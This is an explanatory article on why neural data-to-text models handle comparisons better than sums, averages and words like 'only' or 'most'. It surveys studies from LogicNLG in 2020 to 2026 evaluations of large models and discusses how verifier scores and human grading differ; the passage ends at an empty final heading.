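# Why neural text generators struggle with numeric aggregation and logical operators

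## Tables, operations and true sentences

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of ordinary language from structured data, such as a weather report from forecast figures or a paragraph on a company's quarter from its accounts. Older systems work as a pipeline, which van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) describe in *Natural Language Generation*. One module decides what to report, others order the material and choose the words, and the last produces grammatical sentences. Neural systems replace the modules with a single trained model that maps data straight to text. This made the text more fluent, but according to van Miltenburg and Lin, neural text is not always factually correct, whereas text from hand-written rules generally is.

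Neural models that describe tables can often state correctly which of two events came first or which entry scored higher. They have done much worse with averages, sums, and claims that something is true of only one row. The difference lies in what a model must work out from the table before it can write the sentence, even though the sentences look equally simple. Five home matches of an invented football club illustrate this.

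| Month | Opponent | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leeds | 9,800 |
| April | Derby | 10,200 |
| May | Hull | 7,000 |
| June | Leeds | 12,000 |
| July | York | 11,000 |

### From table to sentence

A language model takes in a sequence of text, so a program first flattens the table. *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the LogicNLG dataset, did this with a template that goes through the cells row by row. The table of matches would become roughly "row one's month is March; the opponent is Leeds; the attendance is 9,800; row two's month is April", and so on. *PLoG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) instead wrapped every cell in tags that give its column heading and row number. Both methods put several words between figures that were directly under one another in the table. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues,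 2019) identified such gaps as a difficulty for models that check sentences against flattened tables.

A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word or number, that the model reads or writes as one unit. The pretrained models in the LogicNLG experiments had a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A common word such as "match" is usually one token, while 10,200 may take several.

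Two designs are common. In an encoder-decoder, or sequence-to-sequence, model such as T5 or BART, an encoder turns the input tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder writes the sentence from those vectors. The other design, used by GPT-2, has no separate encoder. The model treats the flattened table as the opening of a text and continues it. All three are pretrained language models, meaning they were trained to predict tokens in a large body of general text before any training on tables. Developers can train such a model further on pairs of tables and sentences, but with recent large models they often just put the table and an instruction into a prompt.

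In both designs the sentence normally comes out one token at a time, from left to right. If C is the input and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the output tokens, the model gives the whole sentence the probability

P(w | C) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | w₁, C) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, C) × …

The model produces each token in a single pass of the input through its layers, then adds that token to the input for the next pass. Chen and colleagues point out in the LogicNLG paper that an ordinary model cannot change a wrong figure after writing it.

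Suppose a model has written "The average attendance was". The next pass must produce the first piece of the correct figure, so the network must already have done the adding and dividing internally. A chain of thought loosens this constraint by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In this example, the steps are the running totals 9,800, 20,000, 27,000, 39,000 and 50,000, followed by a division by five. Each written step becomes input to later passes, so no single pass has to do the whole calculation.

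### Twelve operations on five matches

An operation turns table cells into a claim. The match table supports at least one true sentence for each relevant operation.

| Operation | A true sentence | Can the answer come straight from a cell? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The Derby match came before the Hull match. | Yes, the names |
| Comparison | The York match drew a larger crowd than the Derby match. | Yes, the names |
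| Superlative | The largest crowd, 12,000, came in June. | Yes |
| Ordinal | The York match drew the second-largest crowd. | The name, but not the rank |
| Count | Three matches drew more than 10,000 spectators. | No |
| Sum | The five matches drew 50,000 spectators in total. | No |
| Average | The average attendance was 10,000. | No |
| Unique | The club faced four different opponents. | No |
| Only | Only the Hull match drew fewer than 9,000 spectators. | The name, but not "only" |
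| All | All the matches drew at least 7,000 spectators. | The figure, but not "all" |
| Majority | Most of the matches drew more than 10,000 spectators. | No |
| Negation | The Derby match did not draw the largest crowd. | The name, but not "not" |

"Unique" here means the number of different values in a column, as in LogicNLG, so Leeds counts once even though the club played it twice. *Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a dataset from largely the same team, uses "unique" for a row that alone meets some condition, which is "only" in the table above. "Aggregation" here covers sums and averages over several rows, but in writing on the older pipelines it means grouping facts into sentences.

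The right-hand column matters because neural generators copy fairly well. Some even have a copy mechanism, a component that lets the decoder take tokens directly from the input. This mechanism can supply "York" or 12,000 if it picks the right cell, but it can't supply the total, because 50,000 doesn't appear in the table. The average is even easier to get wrong, because 10,200 does appear in the table and is close enough to the true average to look plausible. A generator could copy it and produce the fluent but false sentence "The average attendance was 10,200."

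The operations can be sorted into three groups. Numeric operations calculate a number, usually one that no cell contains, such as a count, a sum, an average or the number of different opponents. Logical operators are words that specify how many rows a claim must hold for, or that negate it, such as "only", "all", "none", "most" and "not". The third group, string-based operations, takes its name from the LogicNLG paper, in which Chen and colleagues contrast "string-based" with "numeric-based" operations. String-based operations are those a model could supposedly handle from the text of the cells, such as putting two matches in order. The paper does not classify every operation as one or the other.

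The logical operators have exact truth conditions. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) writes them as relations between two sets of rows. R contains the rows that the claim is about, S contains the rows that have the property in question, and |R| is the number of rows in R.

- All: R ⊆ S, so every row in R is also in S.
- Some: R ∩ S ≠ ∅, so the two sets share at least one row.
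- No: R ∩ S = ∅, so they share none.
- Most: |R ∩ S| > ½|R|, so more than half of R lies in S.
- Exactly n: |R ∩ S| = n.

Three of the five matches had more than 10,000 spectators (Derby, the June match against Leeds, and York), so "most", "some" and "exactly three" are true of the table, and "all" and "no" are false. If Derby had drawn 9,900, the count would fall to two and "most" would become false, although the other four rows would be unchanged. "Only" requires that exactly one row meet the condition and that it be the row named. To establish that only the Hull match fell below 9,000, one has to rule out the other four.

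The boundaries between the groups are disputed. A superlative looks string-based because its answer is a name or figure from a cell, but finding that cell requires the values of the numbers. If the five attendances are compared as strings, character by character, 9,800 comes out as the "largest" because 9 sorts after 1 and 7. Trigg and Hougen (2025), in their survey *Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, accordingly class finding the tallest of three people as numerical reasoning, which they treat as a subset of logical reasoning. Liu and colleagues list ranking the values in a column alongside averaging as operations that are difficult for language models. The Hull sentence also belongs to more than one group, because it needs a numeric comparison in every row before "only" can apply.

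### Running a sentence as a program

A logical form removes this vagueness. It is a small program that spells out the operation behind a sentence and that a computer can run on the table. In the notation of Logic2Text, "Three matches drew more than 10,000 spectators" becomes:

`eq { count { filter_greater { all_rows ; attendance ; 10,000 } } ; 3 }`

The program runs from the inside out. `filter_greater` starts with all five rows and keeps those whose attendance exceeds 10,000: Derby (10,200), Leeds in June (12,000) and York (11,000). `count` receives these three rows and returns 3. `eq` compares that 3 with the 3 in the sentence and returns true. Drawn as a tree, the form has seven nodes, three of which are functions. The average form in Logic2Text has nine nodes.

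The Hull sentence needs two checks joined by `and`:

`and { only { filter_less { all_rows ; attendance ; 9,000 } } ; eq { hop { filter_less { all_rows ; attendance ; 9,000 } ; opponent } ; Hull } }`

Here `filter_less` keeps one row, the May match. `only` returns true because exactly one row is left. `hop` reads the opponent from that row, `eq` confirms that it is Hull, and `and` returns true because both of its arguments are true.

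A program that returns true holds for the table, but it may not mean what the sentence means. If 9,900 replaces 10,000 in the first form, the form still returns true but expresses a different claim. Logic2Text therefore ran every form on its table, then asked people whether a plain-language reading of the form matched the original description.

### Judging fidelity

A generated sentence has fidelity if it is true of the table it describes. Under Trigg and Hougen's strict definition, every conclusion in the sentence must follow from the information in the table. "Rain kept the Hull crowd down to 7,000" fails this test, even if it did rain that day.

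The traditional automatic scores for generated text do not measure whether a sentence is true. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences that a generated sentence shares with one or more human-written references. If the reference is "The average attendance was 10,000", a false sentence that changes only the number to 11,000 scores much higher than a true sentence about York, which shares almost no wording with the reference. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) compared ordinary left-to-right models with diffusion models, which fill in text over repeated rounds, and found that greater similarity to the references did not systematically mean greater faithfulness.

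Human judgement is the standard for deciding whether a generated sentence is correct. For LogicNLG, graduate students in computer science sorted sentences into four grades: nonsense, fluent but wrong, partly correct (several facts, at least one of them right) and correct. Liu and colleagues used the same grades with three judges per sentence, and accepted a sentence as correct if at least two of them gave it the top grade. Their judges checked each sentence against the table alone, without the references, because a sentence can be true even if no reference mentions the fact it states.

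Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so most published scores come from a verifier, a trained model that judges sentences automatically. To compute SP-Acc (semantic parsing accuracy), a parser links the names and numbers in each generated sentence to the table, then searches through combinations of functions for programs that might express the sentence. A trained ranker picks the program that seems to fit the sentence best, and that program runs on the table. SP-Acc is the share of generated sentences for which the chosen program returns true.

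The weak point is the choice of program. For example, "Two matches drew more than 10,000 spectators" is false, but if the parser picks `filter_less` instead of `filter_greater`, it counts the two matches below 10,000 and marks the sentence true. The ranker's training makes such errors more likely. Nobody had written correct programs for the LogicNLG sentences, so the training treated any program that returned true for a true sentence as a good example, even if it didn't capture the meaning.

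NLI-Acc takes its name from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A model called Table-BERT takes the flattened table and the sentence and outputs the probability that the table supports the sentence, without using a program. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as true. Table-BERT was trained on TabFact, a set of about 118,000 statements on some 16,000 Wikipedia tables. Workers wrote true statements, then rewrote them into false ones. The TabFact team did not let them simply insert "not" or "never", because a model could then have identified the false statements by their wording.

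TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc use the same method but replace Table-BERT with stronger models. TAPEX had already been trained to imitate the results of database queries. Liu and colleagues introduced both scores after finding that the SP-Acc parser often produced irrelevant programs and that Table-BERT accepted sentences too readily. However, none of the three entailment models executes operations on the table. When one of them accepts "The five matches drew 50,000 spectators in total", there is no guarantee that it has added up the attendance column.

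A newer method again uses programs, but has a large language model write them. Eida and colleagues give the model the column headings and the claims, without the cell values. The model writes a Python function for each claim, and the function then runs on the real table. The verdicts matched human labels for 91.2 per cent of the claims. In *Logic-Level Evaluation of Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, Trigg, Hougen and Bilal (2026) found that using a different verifier can change which model comes out ahead.

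## The 2020 human analysis of operations

The ranking of easy and hard operations comes from the LogicNLG paper, which Chen and colleagues presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. Earlier datasets mostly required sentences that restate table cells, such as "The Hull match drew 7,000 spectators." LogicNLG requires sentences that can be inferred from the table but are not stated in it. The team trained the main kinds of generator then in use on such sentences and had people check the output.

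### Where the sentences came from

LogicNLG reuses sentences from TabFact, a collection of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables. Chen and colleagues gathered those statements from crowd workers in two batches. One batch paid workers 45 US cents for five statements that restated single rows. The other paid 75 cents for five and required them to combine several rows through operations such as a maximum, a count, a difference or an average.

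LogicNLG consists of the roughly 37,000 true statements from the better-paid batch: 28,450 for training, 4,260 for choosing between versions of a model and 4,305 for testing. They cover 7,392 tables, mostly on sport, politics and entertainment, with five statements per table. The statements average 11 words and have simple grammar, which keeps the focus on the logic.

LogicNLG provides limited evidence about logical operators. Workers were instructed to avoid vague words such as "most", so majority claims are probably rare. The nine operations that the team analysed also do not include "all" or "not".

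### Models and scores

Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained only on LogicNLG. The models trained only on LogicNLG used either an LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence step by step and updates a running memory, or a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which each position can draw directly on the others. Both had a copy mechanism. The pretrained models were GPT-2 and BERT. BERT originally learned to fill in masked words, so the team adapted it to write sentences.

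The pretrained models received only the table columns that a program had matched to each human-written sentence. Whole tables made the output much worse, partly because they were too long. This selection helped the models choose what to describe, but it may have hurt some operations more than others. In "The average attendance was 10,000", for example, the number matches no cell, and only the word "attendance" points to the right column. If the program misses that column, the model can't calculate the average. A similar program in the TabFact work correctly linked only 58 of 100 sampled statements.

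The team also tried three training methods. Maximum likelihood, the standard one, raises the probability of the human-written sentence. Adversarial regularisation adds a penalty. A program replaces names or numbers in the sentence with others from the same table, and training then maximises

log P(Y | T) − λ log P(Y′ | T)

where T is the table, Y the original sentence, Y′ the altered copy and λ the weight of the penalty. The replacements are random, so an altered copy can still be true. If Hull replaces Derby in "The York match drew a larger crowd than the Derby match", the penalty falls on a correct claim.

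In reinforcement learning, the model completes a sentence, the SP-Acc parser labels it true or false, and training makes the choices that led to a "true" label more likely. Another variant, coarse-to-fine generation, keeps likelihood training but has the model write a template with blanks for names and numbers before it writes the sentence.

| Model | Training | Perplexity | BLEU-3 | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | Adv-Acc |
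|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Likelihood | 27.9 | 7.1 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | Likelihood | 26.9 | 8.4 | 38.9 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| BERT, large | Likelihood | 6.3 | 13.5 | 44.4 | 73.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2, medium | Likelihood | 6.8 | 14.2 | 44.7 | 74.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-2, medium | Adversarial | 10.1 | 10.8 | 44.1 | 73.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-2, medium | Reinforcement | 10.0 | 10.0 | 45.5 | 73.3 | 63.7 |
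| GPT-2, medium, template first | Likelihood | – | 14.6 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 66.0 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the human-written sentences, and lower is better. For Adv-Acc, workers created pairs of sentences by changing as few words as possible in a true sentence to reverse its logic, for example by turning "more" into "less". Adv-Acc is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the true sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50.

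Pretraining made by far the largest difference. The special training methods mainly improved the scores they targeted, and only slightly. Reinforcement learning added 0.8 points to SP-Acc, and the adversarial penalty added 1.1 points to Adv-Acc. Both made the text less fluent. Even the best model gave the true sentence the higher probability in only 66 per cent of the pairs, although this test does not require it to write anything.

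### How the operations ranked

Graduate students then graded 200 sentences from the models. They found much less nonsense from the pretrained models than from the others. Reinforcement learning and adversarial training increased the nonsense, while the template step raised the share of correct and partly correct sentences. Even for the best model, only slightly over 20 per cent of sentences were logically correct.

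Pretrained models had scored far higher with the verifiers than with human judges, at 41 to 46 on SP-Acc and 68 to 76 on NLI-Acc. When Chen and colleagues tested the two verifiers on sentences from the altered pairs, the parser was right on 60 per cent and Table-BERT on 65 per cent. They concluded that the scores could not be read as the true share of correct sentences, though the verifiers' rankings of the models broadly matched those of people.

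The team examined how well the best model expressed each of the nine most frequent operations. One of these, both/neither, is used to state what two entries have in common, as in "The Derby and York matches both drew more than 10,000 spectators."

| Result for the best model | Operations |
|---|---|
| Best | Order, comparison, both/neither |
| Reasonably good | Superlative, count |
| Much worse | Only, unique |
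| Unable | Sum, average |

Chen and colleagues summarized this by saying that string-based operations are easier than numeric ones. Their ranking fits that summary poorly, because count was not among the worst operations. Although counts are calculated numbers, the model handled them about as well as superlatives and much better than "only", which doesn't require a calculated number in the sentence.

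In the paper's sample output, GPT-2 made both correct and incorrect counts from a table of six basketball games played by the Golden State Warriors. It correctly wrote that Stephen Jackson was the leading scorer five times and that the team lost two home games. It also wrote that the Warriors played Seattle twice, but the table lists only one such game.

The number of rows each operation needs would explain the top of the ranking at least as well. Order, comparison and both/neither usually concern two entries, whereas the other operations usually require a whole column. Whether an operation involves numbers does not distinguish the two groups, since comparing the York and Derby crowds means comparing 11,000 with 10,200.

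### Chance and other explanations

A guess is much more likely to be right for some operations than for others. Ignoring ties, a comparison of two crowds has only two possible outcomes, while a total attendance could be any of thousands of numbers. The ranking could therefore look much the same even if the model were equally good at every operation.

Suppose that a model works out the answer in a share k of its sentences and guesses in the rest. If g is the probability that a guess is right, the model's accuracy is

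a = k + (1 − k)g

The table below applies this to the five matches with k = 0.2 throughout, so the model is equally skilled at all operations.

| Claim | What a guess must get right | Accuracy from guessing alone (g) | Accuracy with k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One of two directions | 50% | 60% |
| Superlative | One of five matches | 20% | 36% |
| Count | A whole number from 1 to 5 | 20% | 36% |
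| Only | A condition that one match alone meets, and that match | 7.5% | 26% |
| Average | One of 5,001 whole numbers from 7,000 to 12,000 | 0.02% | 20% |

The figure for "only" assumes that the model picks at random among eight conditions: more or fewer than 8,000, 9,000, 10,000 or 11,000 spectators. Three of the eight (fewer than 8,000, fewer than 9,000 and more than 11,000) are each met by only one match. A random choice of match is right one time in five, which gives 3/8 × 1/5, or 7.5 per cent.

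Both columns of percentages rank the operations in the same order as the human analysis. In the guessing column, where the model has no skill, accuracy on averages is practically zero, as it was in 2020. GPT-2 did have some skill, since its best Adv-Acc of 66 per cent corresponds to k = 0.32 under the same formula. But that score pools all the operations, so it can't show whether GPT-2 was equally skilled at each one.

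Real models do not guess evenly. People tend to write small counts, so a model that has learned this pattern will guess right more often than one that picks any number up to the number of rows. The model did much worse on "unique" than on counts, and chance does not explain that gap, if it is real. The number of different opponents also lies between 1 and 5, so a guess should be right about as often as it is for a count.

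Tests that ask for a verdict of true or false avoid the problem, because chance is near 50 per cent for every operation. TabFact reports such a test. Table-BERT correctly judged 79 per cent of the statements in the simple batch but only 58 per cent in the complex batch, so operations were hard for a neural model even when chance was equal. The paper's other verifier, which searched for programs and ran them, did no better on the complex batch as a whole. On a smaller sample of 200 statements, however, it outperformed Table-BERT on the operations, especially counts and superlatives. This is evidence of a real weakness in the neural model, though in judging sentences rather than writing them.

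The human analysis was also small. The largest sample the paper mentions is the 200 sentences, which came from several models. Even if all 200 had come from the best model and been spread evenly over nine operations, each operation would have had only about 22. With 22 sentences, 10 correct is compatible with a true rate of about 27 to 65 per cent, and 4 correct with a rate of about 7 to 39 per cent. Operations in the middle of the ranking could therefore easily change places in a new sample. The failure on sums and averages is more secure, because even with only 22 sentences, 0 correct would put the true rate below about 15 per cent.

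The sentences were probably not spread evenly across operations, because nobody specified which operation the model should use. It could produce many superlatives and hardly any averages, and it could use an operation mostly on tables where that operation was easy. Logic2Text, by contrast, pairs each of its 10,753 descriptions with a logical form, which fixes the operation in advance.

Counts and superlatives were also the most frequent operations in a sample of TabFact statements, so the model was trained on more examples of them than of sums. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because order was among the model's best operations even though only about 1,200 LogicNLG sentences, roughly 3 per cent, use "before" or "after".

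The study supports a narrower conclusion than its summary states. One GPT-2 model did best on claims about two entries and failed on sums and averages. An analysis of finished sentences can't show whether the numbers themselves caused the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that it was difficult to find the source of the errors by looking into the model.

### A second early test on scientific tables

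Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues set a harder task in *SciGen* (2021). They collected tables of results from computer science articles and asked one of each article's authors to mark the passages that described the table. They kept only descriptions that involved arithmetic reasoning, which for them includes finding a maximum, comparing values and subtracting. This produced about 1,300 table-description pairs. The average table had about 35 numeric cells and the average description 116 words, so a model had to make several linked claims instead of one.

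The team trained BART and T5 on three training sets of different sizes. The smallest had 200 descriptions marked by experts. The medium set added 13,407 that a program had extracted from articles on language processing, and the large set added another 26,362, mostly from articles on machine learning. For 58 test tables, human evaluators split each generated description into statements and judged each one against the table. A statement counted as incorrect if it concerned the table but drew a wrong conclusion, and as hallucinated if it had nothing to do with the table.

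| Model | Training set | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Small | 10% | 46% | 44% |
| BART | Medium | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| BART | Large | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| T5-large | Small | 8% | 66% | 26% |
| T5-large | Medium | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| T5-large | Large | 35% | 51% | 14% |

Moosavi and colleagues report the other two shares, and the incorrect shares are the remainder. At best, 39 per cent of the statements were correct. The SciGen evaluators scored each statement separately, while the LogicNLG graders required a whole sentence to be right, so this figure does not show that the SciGen models are better than the LogicNLG ones.

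When the training set grew from medium to large, T5's hallucinations fell from 22 to 14 per cent, but its incorrect statements rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The extra examples kept the text on the subject of the table without making the conclusions true. Moosavi and colleagues suggest that the added machine learning articles may have been too different from the test tables, so more data closer to those tables might still have helped.

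SciGen does not rank the operations, so it can't confirm the order found in 2020. One example shows that comparisons could also go wrong. A table listed the accuracy of several translation systems on two tests. BART generated a statement that one system was slightly better than another on both, although it had scored lower on each, with 66.4 against 76.2 on one test and 65.6 against 76.6 on the other. Comparison had been among the operations handled best in LogicNLG, but there the model generated one short sentence at a time and was given only selected columns.

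The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In an early version of the SciGen paper, *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables*, Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues (2021) wrote that neither more data nor large pretrained models alone would solve the task. Their evidence could not establish this, because it came from three models with at most 770 million parameters (the values adjusted during training) and about 40,000 training pairs. The final version claims only that the models of the time were still "severely limited".

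## Whether the pattern holds in later models

By 2023 the best language models wrote far more true sentences about tables than GPT-2 had. In *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people mark generated sentences about LogicNLG tables as true or false. GPT-4 reached 92 per cent when the prompt included two examples and asked for a chain of thought. The GPT-2 model that writes a template first reached 54 per cent. In 2020, graders had judged little more than 20 per cent of the best model's sentences correct. Much of the gap between 20 and 54 per cent probably comes from the grading, since the 2020 graders could also call a sentence partly correct. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and how the operations rank within one study is more informative.

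An overall percentage can also obscure a model's weakness at an operation it rarely attempts. GPT-3.5, for instance, tended to write numeric comparisons and leave out other facts. Zhao and colleagues therefore built LoTNLG, a version of the LogicNLG test set in which annotators labelled the operations behind each sentence. Models had to write sentences using the labelled operations. According to the automatic scores, only GPT-4 could follow the labels and still write true sentences.

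### Running the operations

Trigg (2026), in *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence*, a doctoral dissertation, separated the operations more strictly. Trigg took 700 examples from Logic2Text, 100 for each of seven operations, and gave 15 models four tasks:

- run a logical form on its table and write out every step
- turn the form into a sentence
- name the operation behind that sentence
- write a new true sentence about another part of the table, without a form

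The five large models are GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The other ten have between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The newest, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in late 2025, so the results are about a year behind the strongest models of December 2026.

In the first task, the model writes a trace that lists each function, its input and output rows, the cells used and the intermediate results. Trigg marked an answer correct only if the whole trace matched the reference. The table gives the percentage of correct traces.

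| Operation | Five larger models | Ten smaller models | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 85.4 | 78.2 | Wrong sum or average, wrong rows |
| Ordinal | 85.6 | 86.3 | Wrong rank, mishandled ties |
| Count | 88.0 | 82.5 | Missed or extra rows |
| Only | 92.6 | 88.4 | Filter leaves no row, or several |
| Superlative | 92.8 | 89.2 | Maximum taken over too many rows |
| Comparison | 93.6 | 86.8 | Mismatched units or number formats |
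| Majority | 94.6 | 91.6 | Wrong threshold for "most" |

The larger models still do worst on sums and averages, as in 2020, though they no longer fail completely. Results are now worse for counts than for superlatives, whereas the 2020 analysis grouped the two together. Results for "only", which was among the weak operations in 2020, are now level with those for superlatives.

The low ordinal score is consistent with the good result for order in 2020 because the two operations differ. Order usually concerns two entries, while an ordinal claim requires ranking the whole column. Ordinal claims were not among the nine operations of 2020.

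GPT-5.1 accounts for part of the gap. It scored 71 per cent on aggregation and 67 on ordinals, well below the other large models. The remaining four average 89 per cent on aggregation and counts and 90 on ordinals, against 95 or 96 on the other operations. The same three operations still have the lowest scores, but the differences are modest.

Trigg inspected DeepSeek-V3.2's mismatches by hand and used a language model to help summarise those of the other large models. Most errors came from choosing the wrong rows or from disagreement over whether two pieces of text matched, which can affect almost any operation. Others were specific to one operation. A model might average 8, 10 and 14 to 12 instead of 10.67, or pick whichever entry came first when two prices tied for second-lowest. A model also treated "most" of five rows as at least four, so it would reject the claim that most of five football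 matches drew more than 10,000 spectators when three of them had.

Some mismatches come from how answers are compared rather than from faulty reasoning. Trigg's list includes an answer of "6" where the reference has "6 points", and disputes over rounding, such as whether 21.57 should count as equal to 21.43. A stricter or looser comparison would change the same models' scores.

### The expected answer was in the form

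Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with only 4 billion parameters, had the highest average in the execution test, at 96.9 per cent. It scored 100 per cent on aggregation, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 34 per cent. This result would be very surprising if the test measured skill at arithmetic.

The logical forms offer a possible explanation. One of Trigg's examples is:

`round_eq { avg { all_rows ; rank } ; 12.56 } = true`

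This form checks whether the average of the "rank" column is approximately 12.56. The expected average and the final result, "true", are both visible. The corresponding form for the football matches would contain 10,000. A model could list all five rows, copy 10,000 into the trace as the average, and finish with "true" without adding up any numbers.

Copying would help less where the form contains a filter, because the model must still work out which rows pass. In the count of crowds above 10,000, it could copy the 3 but would still have to find the three matches. The aggregation scores are therefore especially doubtful as a measure of calculation. Some models evidently did not copy, since their traces contained wrong sums and averages even though the expected value was available. A model that attempts the arithmetic and makes a mistake can score below one that copies the answer. Rerunning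 the test with the value blanked out would show how much copying affects the scores.

The form also caused errors when models had to name the operation. Many called an average a comparison, explaining that the form compares the average with a number. The larger models named the operation correctly 76 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent for ordinals. Trigg attributes the bias towards "comparison" to the prompt and thinks better instructions could correct it. The bias still shows that writing a true sentence and recognising the operation behind it are separate abilities.

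### From a form to a sentence

A model has less to calculate when it turns a form into words, because the form already supplies the condition and usually the answer. It mainly has to preserve the meaning. In the fourth task, the model must find a claim itself, which is closer to what GPT-2 had to do in 2020. The table shows the average percentage of the larger models' sentences that each verifier accepted, with the form and then without it.

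| Operation | NLI-Acc | TAPAS-Acc | TAPEX-Acc | SP-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 60 → 66 | 78 → 79 | 83 → 85 | 27 → 24 |
| Comparison | 84 → 84 | 87 → 85 | 90 → 84 | 48 → 49 |
| Count | 76 → 78 | 64 → 63 | 80 → 78 | 59 → 55 |
| Majority | 79 → 67 | 75 → 46 | 78 → 50 | 69 → 72 |
| Ordinal | 48 → 71 | 41 → 65 | 53 → 70 | 66 → 68 |
| Superlative | 92 → 90 | 86 → 79 | 85 → 81 | 81 → 63 |
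| Only | 91 → 79 | 88 → 68 | 87 → 64 | 76 → 68 |
| All seven | 76 → 76 | 74 → 69 | 79 → 73 | 61 → 57 |

When models are given the logical form, ordinal sentences score lowest on all three entailment verifiers, at 41 to 53 per cent. On SP-Acc, which converts the sentence back into a program, ordinal sentences rank in the middle and aggregation scores lowest by far. "Only" is among the easiest operations on every measure.

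Trigg then had a graduate student read 40 sentences per operation, all written by Gemma 3 27B from forms, and judge whether each expressed its form fully and correctly. The sample deliberately included many sentences that both TAPAS and TAPEX had rejected, so the check could test the verifiers as well as the model.

For ordinals, the student accepted 32 of the 40 sentences, but only 25 had been accepted by at least one verifier. At least seven of the 15 sentences that both verifiers rejected must therefore have been right. The last column below gives the result of the same subtraction for each operation.

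| Operation | Student accepted, of 40 | Both verifiers rejected | Wrongly rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Aggregation | 36 | 15 | 11 |
| Comparison | 36 | 7 | 3 |
| Only | 35 | 6 | 1 |
| Ordinal | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Superlative | 29 | 16 | 5 |
| Count | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Across the seven operations, at least 40 of the 87 sentences that both verifiers rejected were correct. TAPAS and TAPEX accepted about 55 per cent of all Gemma's ordinal sentences and half of those in the sample, so the sample was not much less favourable to Gemma than the whole set. The student, however, accepted 80 per cent. Much of the apparent weakness on ordinals therefore seems to come from the verifiers' errors.

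Counts were much worse. Only 20 of the 40 count sentences expressed their form, and the student could not confirm 16 of them as true from the table. According to Trigg, a common error with counts is to lose or misstate the filter. For example, "The club played three matches" is false even though "Three matches drew more than 10,000 spectators" is true. Gemma's rate over all its count sentences was probably better than half, because the sample contained a higher share of rejected sentences than the full set did. Still, this is the clearest departure from 2020, when counts ranked in the middle, though it rests on one model and one judge.

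### When the model has to find the claim

The scores for "only" fall from 87 to 64 on TAPEX-Acc and from 88 to 68 on TAPAS-Acc when Trigg withholds the form. The form supplies both the condition and the one row that meets it. Without it, a model has to find both itself, as GPT-2 did, so the high scores with the form do not show that later models have overcome the weakness seen in 2020.

Scores for majority sentences fall even further, by almost 30 points on both TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc. But SP-Acc rises slightly, and in the student's sample, TAPAS and TAPEX both rejected 13 majority sentences that were all correct. The models may have made more errors, or they may have written sentences that TAPAS and TAPEX handle badly.

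Ordinals improve by 17 to 24 points on the entailment verifiers. Trigg attributes this to models writing easier sentences when no form requires a particular operation. A model that should write about the second-largest crowd could instead state the Hull attendance and still receive credit for a true sentence.

Without the form, scores drop more for smaller models than for larger ones. The smaller models' average falls from 71 to 61 on TAPAS-Acc and from 75 to 64 on TAPEX-Acc.

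Aggregation hardly changes on TAPAS-Acc and TAPEX-Acc, and without the form it has the highest TAPEX-Acc score of all. These scores do not show that the 2020 result has reversed, because neither verifier adds up a column, so a plausible but wrong average may pass. The student's score of 36 out of 40 on aggregation does not show this either, because the forms for those sentences already contained the sum or average.

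### New tables and simpler claims

Later models may also have seen the LogicNLG tables during training. To avoid this, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, collected Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. They compared the new tables with the LoTNLG tables and recruited people to highlight errors in the output of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

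People checked three sets of 1,000 generated sentences for incorrect or misleading passages. They marked 392 in the set for the old tables, but only 302 in the set for new tables with the same mix of topics, which was mostly sport. They marked 335 in the set for new tables spread evenly over sport, politics, culture and other topics.

Onderková and colleagues found that the models chose simpler claims about unfamiliar tables, so the lower error counts do not show that they reasoned better. A model might count the television episodes with ratings above 16 per cent in an old table, but state only that France is in qualifying group D when given a new one. The models wrote fewer aggregations and superlatives and so had fewer chances to get them wrong. On closer reading, the researchers also noticed that numerical operations tended to be less accurate. One model wrote that Myanmar had the second-highest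 number of missing people after an earthquake, and that this number equalled the total for all the affected countries.

TAPEX scores rank the operations differently. When the prompt specified the operation, the six models in this part of the study averaged about 84 per cent on aggregation, 75 on counts, 64 on "all" and 56 on negation for the balanced set of new tables. This would make logical operators the main weakness and sums and averages one of the strengths. The result is hard to trust because TAPEX's verdicts had almost no relationship with human judgments.

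### How well verifiers agree with people

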